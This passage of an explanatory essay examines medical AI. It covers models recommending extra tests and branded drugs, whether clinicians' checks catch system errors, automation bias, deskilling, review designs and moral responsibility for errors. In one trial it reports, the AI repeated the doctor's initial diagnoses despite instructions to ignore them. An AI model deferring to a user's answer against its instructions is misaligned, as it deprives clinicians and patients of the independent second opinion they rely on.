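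Another comparison with published advice suggests that models are improving. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared language models' answers with official US recommendations on preventive care and found that newer models' answers matched the recommendations markedly more often. Mismatches occurred mainly because the models gave no definite answer.

The *NEJM AI* study is the better guide to how much a model will recommend if a hospital wants it to draft whole care plans, but it doesn't reliably show how much of that would be waste.

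### From recommendations to care

Neither study shows how many extra tests patients would actually have, since a clinician can ignore a recommendation. Clinicians at Penda's clinics in Kenya often ignored AI Consult's recommendations, and their patients' antibiotics cost slightly less with the tool than without it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports that health workers at two clinics in Nigeria, by contrast, changed what they prescribed for more than half of their patients after a language model commented on their plans. A changed prescription can include fewer drugs as well as more.

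Patients can themselves seek tests that an AI system recommends. Doctors at Rambam, an Israeli hospital, have noticed more patients requesting extensive testing after consulting AI systems, according to American Friends of Rambam. Hi-News.ru reports that in a Russian survey by INVITRO, a laboratory company, 20.9% of respondents said they would definitely have extra tests if an AI recommended them. Ariel and colleagues have not yet tested whether models change their recommendations when a patient insists.

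Models can also make treatment more expensive without recommending more of it. UA.News' *AI tends to recommend expensive branded drugs* describes a test of five models that had to choose among approved products with the same active ingredient. Each ingredient had 5.5 products on average, but one of them, usually a well-known brand, received 97.5% of the first-choice recommendations. The researchers estimated that if US doctors followed this advice, spending on the drugs would rise by about $55.6 million a year, to roughly eleven times its current level. Each prescription would still contain a suitable drug, so a doctor checking it for medical errors might find none.

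### Whether the extra tests find missed disease

Defenders of extra testing can reply that doctors also do harm by ordering too little. In Wu and colleagues' study of harmful advice, most of the severe errors were omissions. The *NEJM AI* study partly supports this reply. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had left out. But this is a share of plans, not of extra orders, so it doesn't show how much of the additional $217 was justified.

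Whether extra testing is worthwhile depends on how likely the patient is to be ill and how much an early diagnosis helps. In the screening example, there are about 11 false alarms for every correct one, so the benefit of finding one case has to outweigh the harm of 11 false alarms. It easily does for a deadly but curable disease if a second blood test can rule the disease out. It is much less likely to if the follow-up is a biopsy and treatment adds little. If 100 of the 450 correct alarms are overdiagnoses, there are at least 14 false alarms for every person who benefits, and the 100 needless treatments add to the harm.

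Many of the extra tests in the *NEJM AI* study were for patients whose physicians had ordered none, presumably because they thought serious disease unlikely. Testing all such patients is much like screening healthy people. Testing makes more sense when a guideline identifies a specific gap, such as when a patient with diabetes hasn't had a kidney test for years, because it is more likely to find something useful. The study did not follow the patients, so nobody knows how many missed diseases the extra tests would have found.

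According to epocrates, one AI system reached the correct diagnosis more often while spending about 19% less on tests. But a hospital that tells a model to recommend less may lose useful tests along with needless ones, since the most cautious models in Wu and colleagues' study tended to leave out things that patients needed. The hospital would have to count both needless tests and missed useful ones before and after the change. Ariel and colleagues measured both kinds of error by pairing cases that called for a test with similar cases that did not.

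## Whether a clinician's check catches the system's errors

A clinician's review of a system's output protects patients only if the clinician can tell wrong outputs from right ones. A clinician who can't will leave some errors in place and replace some correct outputs with wrong ones. Doctors' organisations often respond to worries about a system's errors by assuring people that a clinician will review its output. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), for example, the AMA's chief executive John Whyte says physicians "have to be in the loop".

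### What a check must achieve

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer, for 10,000 patients, and errs in 5% of cases. A clinician reviews every answer. She catches 40% of the errors, but she also wrongly overrides 5% of the correct answers:

| | System wrong | System right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrides | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| Clinician accepts | 300 | 9,025 | 9,325 |
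| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The check removes 200 errors and adds 475. The final error rate is therefore 7.75%, worse than if nobody had checked.

In general, if the system errs in a share e of cases, and the clinician catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share w of its correct answers, the final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

This is lower than e only if w < ec/(1 − e), which here means w must be below about 2.1%. In other words, more than half of the clinician's overrides must be right. In the example, only 30% are.

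The limit on wrong overrides gets stricter as the system improves. A clinician who catches 40% of errors can wrongly override up to 10% of correct answers if the system errs in 20% of cases, but only 0.4% if it errs in 1%. A check that helped with one version of a program can therefore do harm with a better version, even if the clinician works as before.

Some errors are worse than others. If the 200 errors removed are missed cancers and the 475 added are unnecessary second scans, the check is well worth having. Its benefit outweighs its harm if an error removed is, on average, more than about 2.4 times as bad as an error added. A hospital has to count both kinds to judge this, because counting only the errors caught makes any check look useful.

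Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten experimental datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. Four datasets came from medicine (skin cancer and colonoscopy), and the others covered tasks such as spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

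These averages imply that people caught about 45% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode about 18% of its correct answers. At that catch rate, they would have had to wrongly override less than about 13.5% of its correct answers to do better than the AI alone. People with the AI's advice were right in roughly 73.5% of cases, which is better than they did alone but worse than the AI. This is a rough calculation from pooled figures, and in some of the ten datasets people with advice beat the AI.

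### Automation bias

In those data, people mostly erred by ignoring good advice. The opposite failing is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, Geis, Brady and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a clinician acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. In an omission error, she does not notice that the system has failed, for example when she passes a scan as clear because the program marked nothing on it. Omission errors are more likely when radiologists read quickly.

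Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
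|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the table compares accuracy under wrong and correct suggestions, with no figure for reading unaided. The drop in accuracy therefore includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit of correct ones.

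An AI system's errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use it. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70% did so. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, these physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

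Warnings can help clinicians who check a system's advice. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases, and ChatGPT's advice was seriously wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had planted the errors, and the ratings came from three other language models. Other models can probably recognise a planted error more easily than one ChatGPT makes on its own, because they may well make ChatGPT's own errors too.

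Physicians may not correct a system even when their own patients' results contradict it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an unfamiliar drug. The physicians were told that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, they learned whether the patient had recovered. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless. Yet physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others, and judged it more effective in the first group.

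At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover. The label produced the difference it predicted, much as the self-fulfilling predictions about radiotherapy did. A physician could have discovered the mistake by comparing the treated patients in the two groups, but few people do this in their heads. In a second experiment, 118 physicians used a drug that had no effect. They still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and rated its effectiveness in that group at 68 out of 100.

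The task was artificial because the physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label. The experiments also didn't compare the AI's labels with labels from a human colleague, so they don't show that doctors trust AI more than they would trust a colleague.

Doctors resist bad advice better when they can judge the case themselves. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which wrong AI predictions did not mislead primary-care clinicians but often misled lay people. With explanations from a language model, lay people's accuracy fell by about 21% when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test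 the explanation against it, whereas beginners use the explanation to form an opinion.

Explanations may not help beginners even when they are correct. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, but correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with no explanations.

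A clinician is therefore most likely to catch an error when she has the knowledge and evidence to reach her own answer. But hospitals often want a system where clinicians lack the time or expertise to do the work themselves, which weakens the assurance that someone checks everything. Harmful advice also tends to go uncorrected when it matches what the clinician had already decided, as much of it did in the final notes at Penda's clinics.

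### Whether the two together beat either alone

Ideally, a clinician and a system would correct each other's mistakes. Each could have helped the other in the skin study, where the AI did better when signs of disease were subtle and people did better when symptoms were atypical.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, designed a workflow to exploit such differences. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently of the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed, criticise each proposed diagnosis and invite discussion. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

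Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. That gain is much larger than the two points in the earlier GPT-4 experiment, which used the same cases. The new way of working probably explains some of the difference, although more of these doctors had used such AI before.

But the doctors did not beat the AI, which scored 87% by itself. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI's score comes from only 30 answers. The trial therefore shows that doctors working with the AI did better than doctors alone, but not that they did better than the AI alone. In the group that saw the AI second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial again used written cases rather than real patients.

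In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who try to correct it will probably make its results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their main evidence. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people and AI together did better than people alone where people were the stronger of the two, but worse than AI alone where the AI was stronger. A review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform whichever of the two was better alone.

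The arithmetic of overrides makes this conclusion plausible. The meta-analysis also shows that a human and an AI together can outperform either alone when the human is the stronger of the two. Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, as it acknowledges. Two of its authors also have financial interests in medical AI: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI. Another weakness is that in many such experiments a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. A different arrangement may work even if this one fails.

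### Deskilling

Clinicians who rely on a system may lose the skill they need to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using AI software in late 2021 to spot polyps during colonoscopy. The centres used it on some days and not others, so the same doctors still did some procedures without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

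The study was observational, though, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers still found a clear drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't recorded. The reason for the colonoscopy was also unknown in more than a third of cases. Harvey (2025) reports in *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* that some experts suspect fatigue, because the centres were doing more procedures.

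Harvey also reports a detection rate of 25.3% with the software switched on. This was lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier, although randomised trials usually find that such software raises detection. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software could not make up for it, or patients or working conditions had changed. Three months seems too short for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. If the software was responsible, it more likely made them look less carefully.

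The drop may have mattered less to patients than it seems. Doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table gives the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

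| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but once the results were adjusted for differences between patients, they did no better after the AI period than before it.

This trial also compared different periods, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the Polish study. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish measure included adenomas smaller than 5 mm, and doctors could have become worse at finding these without missing more large ones. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a reasonable concern, but nobody has established that it happens.

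If deskilling does occur, it weakens the clinician's check. Suppose the system errs in 5% of cases, and a clinician catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. The final error rate is 3.95%. If deskilling means she catches only 20% of the errors, the final rate rises to 4.95%, barely below the system's 5% without her check.

Deskilling also harms patients who have to rely on clinicians alone. Suppose clinicians used to err in 10% of cases, and years of reliance on the system raise this to 15%. If the error rate is 5% when the system is running, and it is unavailable 2% of the time, the average error rate is 5.2%, still well below the original 10%. Short outages are therefore a weak argument against using the system. But if a serious fault forces the hospital to withdraw it for a year, and the hospital treats 100,000 patients in that time, they will suffer 5,000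 more errors than if it had never adopted the system.

Relying on the system may harm patients who never benefited from it. In the earlier example of selective use, the 10,000 patients in group B stayed with clinicians because the system worked badly for them. If clinicians lose skill by relying on the system for group A, errors in group B rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

### Designs for a better check

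One remedy is to have the clinician commit to a view before seeing the system's answer. In the skin study, people who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more. Committing first also gives the clinician practice and leaves a record of disagreements. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, probably because deferring to the AI improves results when it is much more accurate than the doctor, as it was in that trial.

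The order in which the doctor and the AI answer also affects the AI's diagnoses. When the doctor answered first, the AI was given that answer and tended to repeat it, despite instructions to ignore it. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

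In another design, the clinician and the system judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second clinician decides if they don't. Berger and colleagues tested this by recombining judgements from their ten datasets. This design was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice, and it did better in every dataset.

Adding a second clinician improves the result because people defend their first answer. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice after answering switched only 34% of the time. But the second person rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, while people whose own first answer was correct rejected them 80% of the time. The design therefore works best when the AI is usually right, and it needs a second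 person in 22% to 49% of cases.

A third design lets the system decide the cases in which it is confident and leaves the rest to clinicians. To compare these arrangements for the same 10,000 patients, suppose that clinicians err in 10% of cases, and that the system is confident in 8,000 cases and makes only 80 of its 500 errors there. The other 2,000 cases are also harder for clinicians, who err in 15% of them.

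| | Final errors | Cases clinicians judge |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 500 | None |
| Clinician reviews every output, as in the first example | 775 | 10,000 |
| Second clinician settles disagreements, errors independent | 190 | 10,000, plus 1,400 second opinions |
| Second clinician settles disagreements, errors shared | 434 | 10,000, plus 1,000 second opinions |
| System decides when confident | 380 | 2,000 |

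The fourth row assumes that each clinician also errs in half of the cases the system gets wrong. Most of the benefit of a second clinician then disappears, because nobody reviews the case again when the first clinician and the system make the same mistake. Doctors and programs often miss the same breast cancers, so this row is probably more realistic than the third.

Letting the system decide the cases it is confident about saves the most work and gives clinicians more time for difficult cases. But it depends on the system's confidence reliably indicating its accuracy, and no clinician will catch the 80 confident errors. It could also worsen deskilling, since clinicians would rarely see an ordinary case. A hospital could reduce both problems by sending clinicians a random sample of the confident cases, without telling them which of their cases the system had already decided.

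## Whether clinicians should defer, and who is morally responsible

If a clinician's overrides do more harm than good, the obvious remedy is for her to stop overriding. To defer to a system is to adopt its answer even when her own judgement points the other way. The argument for deferring has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system makes fewer errors on average than the clinician.
2. A clinician owes each patient the option with the best expected outcome, meaning the best average result given what anyone can know in advance.
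3. The system's average performance is the best guide to how well it will do for this patient.
4. The clinician should therefore defer to the system.

*Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding* (Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 German medical students about two imagined AI systems, one for surgery and one for kidney disease. All of the students wanted proof that such a system helps patients. Given that proof, some thought that following the system was the rational choice even when it led to a bad result. Others thought that a doctor must still check whether each recommendation suits the individual patient.

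### Whether the system errs less

The first premise is older than medical AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared predictions experts made in their heads with predictions from simple formulas. The formulas seldom did worse and often did much better. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled later studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that formulas were clearly better in 46% of their 136 comparisons and clinicians in fewer than 6%, with the two within about five percentage points in the rest.

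Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them have pneumonia. A program that answers "pneumonia" every time is right 70 times. A clinician who answers "pneumonia" for 70 patients and "no pneumonia" for 30, with only the records to go on, has to guess which patients are ill. On average she will be right about 49 of the ill patients and 9 of the healthy ones, or 58 in all. She can beat the program only if she knows something that isn't in the record, or if the program is wrong about how common pneumonia is among such patients.

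Clinicians can see and question their patients, and programs go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they lose accuracy within years. Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought that open-ended ones still needed an expert. Whether the first premise is true can therefore depend on the system, task and hospital, so each hospital needs evidence about its own system and tasks.

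### What a clinician owes each patient

Even some people who are wary of AI support the second premise. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, want clinicians to keep authority over every decision, but they accept that a clinician fails in her professional responsibility if she declines a tool proven to reduce errors without a good reason for declining it. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), an interview study about detecting melanoma, points out that once clinicians treat AI as the expert, they can hardly justify ignoring it.

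A system that makes fewer errors than a clinician can still lead to a worse expected outcome, because some errors are more harmful than others. For example, the clinician might raise more false alarms but do less harm overall because she misses fewer cancers.

The premise must also allow for the patient's consent. A clinician owes her patient an honest offer of the best option, but the patient may refuse it. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, assume that patients should ideally be able to accept or refuse the use of AI. A patient can reasonably choose a doctor who errs in 10% of cases over a system that errs in 5%, provided that the patient knows the difference.

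*Beyond Automation* (2026) stresses that patients cannot meaningfully consent if clinicians give them false information or express unjustified certainty. If a system is right for 95% of all patients but only 88% of patients similar to the one being treated, a doctor who tells that patient only the 95% figure misleads her. A patient who gives fully informed consent accepts a known risk of error, but she does not excuse carelessness.

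### Whether the average is the best guide to this patient

The psychologist Gordon Allport doubted that we can learn anything about individuals from averages. He wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. That delinquent will either reoffend or not, depending on the pattern of his own life. Recht contrasts this with the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's point that if every patient were unique in this sense, doctors could not learn from their past patients either.

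In a 1996 reply to critics of statistical prediction, Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between two revolvers. One holds one bullet in its six chambers, and the other holds five. He would be foolish to think the odds don't matter just because he will play only once.

Averages do bear on individuals, but every patient belongs to many groups with different averages. Grove and Meehl use Meehl himself as an example. The death rate for white men aged 75 gave one estimate of his chance of dying within a year. Taking account of his damaged heart valve raised the estimate, his daily five-mile walk lowered it, and his thickened heart muscle raised it again. Each figure is correct for its own group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with enough cases to give a stable figure, but there is no clear threshold for how many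 cases are enough. Ten yes-or-no features divide patients into 1,024 groups, so a test on 20,000 patients would leave an average of about 20 in each. If the system made one error in a group of 20, its true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

A clinician who has good evidence about a narrower group of patients should use that evidence. If patients with kidney disease do worse under the system, as in the earlier example, she should not defer to it when treating them. One or two failures she happens to remember are not good evidence.

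The most relevant patients are often those about whom the clinician and the system disagree. Suppose each gives a yes-or-no answer for 1,000 patients. The system is wrong about 50 and the clinician about 100, including 20 that both get wrong. They disagree about 110 patients, and the system is wrong about 30 of these, so its error rate when she disagrees is 27%, compared with 5% overall. This gives her reason to take her doubts seriously, although she is wrong about the other 80.

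### Meehl's broken leg

Some disagreements are different because the clinician knows a decisive fact that the system doesn't take into account. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If somebody then learned that he had broken his leg a few days earlier and was in a hip cast, nobody would stick with the 84%. The patient in the earlier AI Clinician example, who visibly had too much fluid, is a similar case.

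Meehl replied that clinicians far too often think they have found a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding a formula. Grove and Meehl argue that if clinicians were usually right when they overrode a formula, they would outperform it overall, and studies show that they don't. Clinicians overlook this because they remember the times they were right to override a formula and forget the times they were wrong.

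A broken leg is a good reason to override because anyone can check that the professor is in a cast, and everyone knows what a cast does to his plans for the evening. A feeling that the patient is not a typical case has neither advantage. Suppose that in ten of the 110 disagreements the clinician knows a decisive fact that the system lacks, and she is right in nine of them. In another 30 she merely feels that the patient is unusual, and she is right in six:

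| When the clinician overrides | Overrides | Overrides that are right | Final errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Only when she knows a decisive fact | 10 | 9 | 42 |
| Also when the patient seems unusual | 40 | 15 | 60 |
| Whenever she disagrees | 110 | 30 | 100 |

Grove and Meehl suspect that many disagreements between clinicians and a formula arise only because clinicians weigh the same facts inconsistently, and that these could hide a small number of valuable overrides. If so, banning overrides could make results worse. They recommend a high threshold for overriding instead, though they knew of no study that had tested the idea. Facts decisive enough to justify an override may also be more common than they seem, because there are so many kinds. If each of 100 unrelated facts applies to one patient in 1,000, almost 10% of patients have at least one.

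Grove and Meehl were mainly discussing predictions of human behaviour, where few facts are as decisive as a leg in a cast. Medicine probably has more of them, such as a mislabelled blood sample or an organ that a surgeon has already removed. But systems that read doctors' notes have access to more of these facts than Meehl's formulas did.

A system can draw the wrong conclusion from a decisive fact in the patient's record. The model that rated asthma as protective in pneumonia had asthma among its inputs, but a doctor who knew that these patients did well because they received intensive care would have been right to override it. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (2025) objects that deferring to AI puts what works ahead of understanding why it works. A good track record can be reason enough to follow a recommendation, just as doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they act.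 But a clinician who understands the reasons for a recommendation is better able to recognise a patient to whom the track record doesn't apply.

The argument therefore supports deferring by default once a system has proved reliable on similar patients, with exceptions for decisive facts that somebody else could check. Clinicians who believe they can spot other exceptions should let someone record how often they are right, as Meehl proposed for the clinician who says "This one is different." Grove and Meehl thought that a clerk could keep the tally and that a few hundred cases would be enough.

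### Control and knowledge

A clinician who defers for good reasons will still sometimes follow a wrong recommendation. Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an action, which Habli and colleagues describe as control over the action and enough understanding of what it is and its probable consequences. Lacking either one excuses a person only if the lack is not their own fault. For example, a doctor who never opened the patient's file is not excused by not knowing what was in it.

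Suppose a radiologist uses a program that has made fewer errors than radiologists on the kind of scans she reads. The program rates a scan as clear and gives no reasons. She wonders about a faint shadow but defers to the program, and a year later another doctor finds that the shadow was a tumour.

She controlled the last step, since she could have ordered another scan, but she could not control how the program read this one. She may also have been less free to go against the program than she appeared. Smith and colleagues imagine a clinician whose national health authority has endorsed a system, whose hospital has paid for it, whose insurer expects her to use it and whose patient wants her to.

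The radiologist knew that the program would miss some tumours, but not that it had missed this one. She therefore meets both conditions for being responsible for her decision to rely on the program, which was reasonable, but not for the program's mistake. A doctor who acts on a wrong laboratory result, with no sign of an error, is in much the same position. The radiologist would deserve blame if the tumour had been obvious, or if she had used the program on a kind of scan that nobody had tested it on.

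### The clinician's bind

Smith and colleagues argue that a clinician who uses an opaque system is at fault if a patient suffers because she followed a wrong output or rejected a right one, even though she has no way to tell which outputs are right. Developers warn clinicians to check the output, while promoting the system as able to find things that clinicians cannot. Habli and colleagues describe a related dilemma, in which clinicians either form their own opinion every time, so that the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly. Smith and colleagues conclude that a clinician who has to bear all the blame would be justified in refusing to use the system, and patients would then lose its benefits.

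Part of the dilemma comes from judging decisions by their outcomes. In the worked example, the clinician disagrees with the system about 100 patients and knows no decisive fact about any of them. If she always defers, 21 of them get a wrong answer, compared with 79 if she always overrides. She cannot tell which patients the 21 are, but she can know that deferring is the better policy, and she is not at fault for following it even when the system is wrong.

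This solution depends on figures that the clinician may not have. If a hospital has never counted who is right when its clinicians and its system disagree, and it tells staff both to trust the system and to check everything, they have no good way to decide when to defer. The hospital then bears some responsibility if they wrongly defer to the system or wrongly overrule it.

Other people may also judge clinicians less harshly than the bind implies. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), American lay people and German physicians rated the decisions of a fictional doctor. When the AI recommended non-standard care, accepting or rejecting the advice made no significant difference to the doctor's ratings. The ratings were more favourable when the doctor accepted advice that matched standard care.

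### Keeping responsibility with the clinician

Any view about who is responsible has to deal with both single errors and errors that appear only in the total. The radiologist's missed tumour is a single error. An error of the second kind could occur in a hypothetical country that screens a million people a year, 6,000 of whom have cancer. A software update raises the share of cancers missed from 20% to 21%, or from 1,200 a year to 1,260. If 600 radiologists share the work, each is involved in one extra miss every ten years on average, and nobody can say which patients are the extra 60.

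One view is that responsibility stays with the clinician because an AI system cannot bear it. According to Omeljančiuk and colleagues, a moral agent has to understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and AI does none of these. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a systematic review, reports that most of the authors it covers also hold that doctors remain responsible for the consequences when they delegate tasks to AI.

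This view is right that a patient needs a person who will answer to her. But the clinician is not necessarily responsible just because the system cannot be. A pacemaker cannot be responsible either, and when one fails, people first consider whether its manufacturer is to blame.

Smith and colleagues distinguish a duty to look after someone from accountability for having failed to do so. After the missed tumour, the radiologist still has a duty to tell the patient what happened, help to arrange treatment and report the miss, but this doesn't mean she deserves blame. If people blame her, she becomes what Smith and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame that belongs to others as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Her employer will usually pay any compensation, but being blamed can still harm her professionally and personally, and it gives the developer less reason to make the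 program safer.

The view is of little help in the national case. The 600 radiologists worked as carefully after the update as before, and none of them could have noticed one extra miss in ten years. Blaming them all would not identify anything that any of them should have done differently.

### A responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns does not fit this pattern, because its maker cannot predict what it will do and its user cannot control it.

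One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also made false alarms more common. A healthy person it wrongly diagnoses may suffer badly, but Matthias thinks nobody can fairly blame the programmers, who did the best they could. The program is intended for places without an experienced pathologist, so there is also no expert to check every result.

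Much of his argument concerns machines that keep learning while in use. Many medical systems stop changing once their developers freeze them, so a hospital can measure their error rates in advance, though it still cannot predict which patients the errors will affect.

There may well be a responsibility gap in the case of the missed tumour. If the developer tested the program properly, the hospital monitored it and the radiologist had good reason to defer, nobody did anything wrong. Such gaps also occur without AI. The doctor who gave penicillin to a woman with an unknown allergy was not to blame for her death either. Matthias himself notes that society already spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. The patient with the missed tumour still needs treatment, an explanation and perhaps compensation, and she can have them even if nobody is to blame.

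A responsibility gap is much less convincing for the software update. Nobody could have foreseen each extra miss, but the developer could have looked for the increase by running both versions on several thousand old scans with known cancers. Matthias objects that a statistical fact about a machine does not guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible for them. That is true of each patient's missed tumour, but it does not excuse anyone who failed to measure the rate of misses.

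### Sharing responsibility

Smith and colleagues want developers to share responsibility with clinicians and hospitals, because developers choose freely to sell systems that influence treatment. Developers can also foresee that the systems will sometimes be wrong and that busy clinicians will sometimes accept the wrong outputs, even if nobody can predict the particular errors, which are "foreseeably unforeseeable". Warning users reduces the developers' responsibility but does not remove it.

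If a hospital had used the pneumonia model, an overworked doctor might have sent home a patient with asthma who needed intensive care. Smith and colleagues would hold both the doctor and the developer responsible, because the doctor should have known that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and the developer should have found the pattern before release. They would treat the developer as a group, since tracing a bad recommendation to one programmer would be nearly impossible. Each party's share of responsibility would vary from case to case, ideally under criteria that everyone had agreed on before using the system, and pooled insurance could pay for the harm.

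A weakness of this approach is that everyone who shares responsibility can blame somebody else. Shared responsibility protects patients only if each party answers for a particular task. The developer can test the system and disclose its weaknesses, the hospital can check it on its own patients and give staff time to review the output, and the clinician can watch for decisive facts. If the developer knew that its program was poor at faint shadows and the hospital never passed this on, they bear most of the blame for the missed tumour. For the extra 60, the developer answers for releasing an update without comparing it with the old version, and the health service answers for installing it without asking for the comparison, while the radiologists bear almost no blame.

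### Answering for the choice to deploy

Another view is that whoever decides to use a system is responsible for its foreseeable error rate. A health service that runs the program on a million people knows that the program will miss about 1,200 tumours, but not whose. Matthias comes close to this view when he remarks in a footnote that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. But "society" is too vague, because a particular body approves the program and signs the contract.

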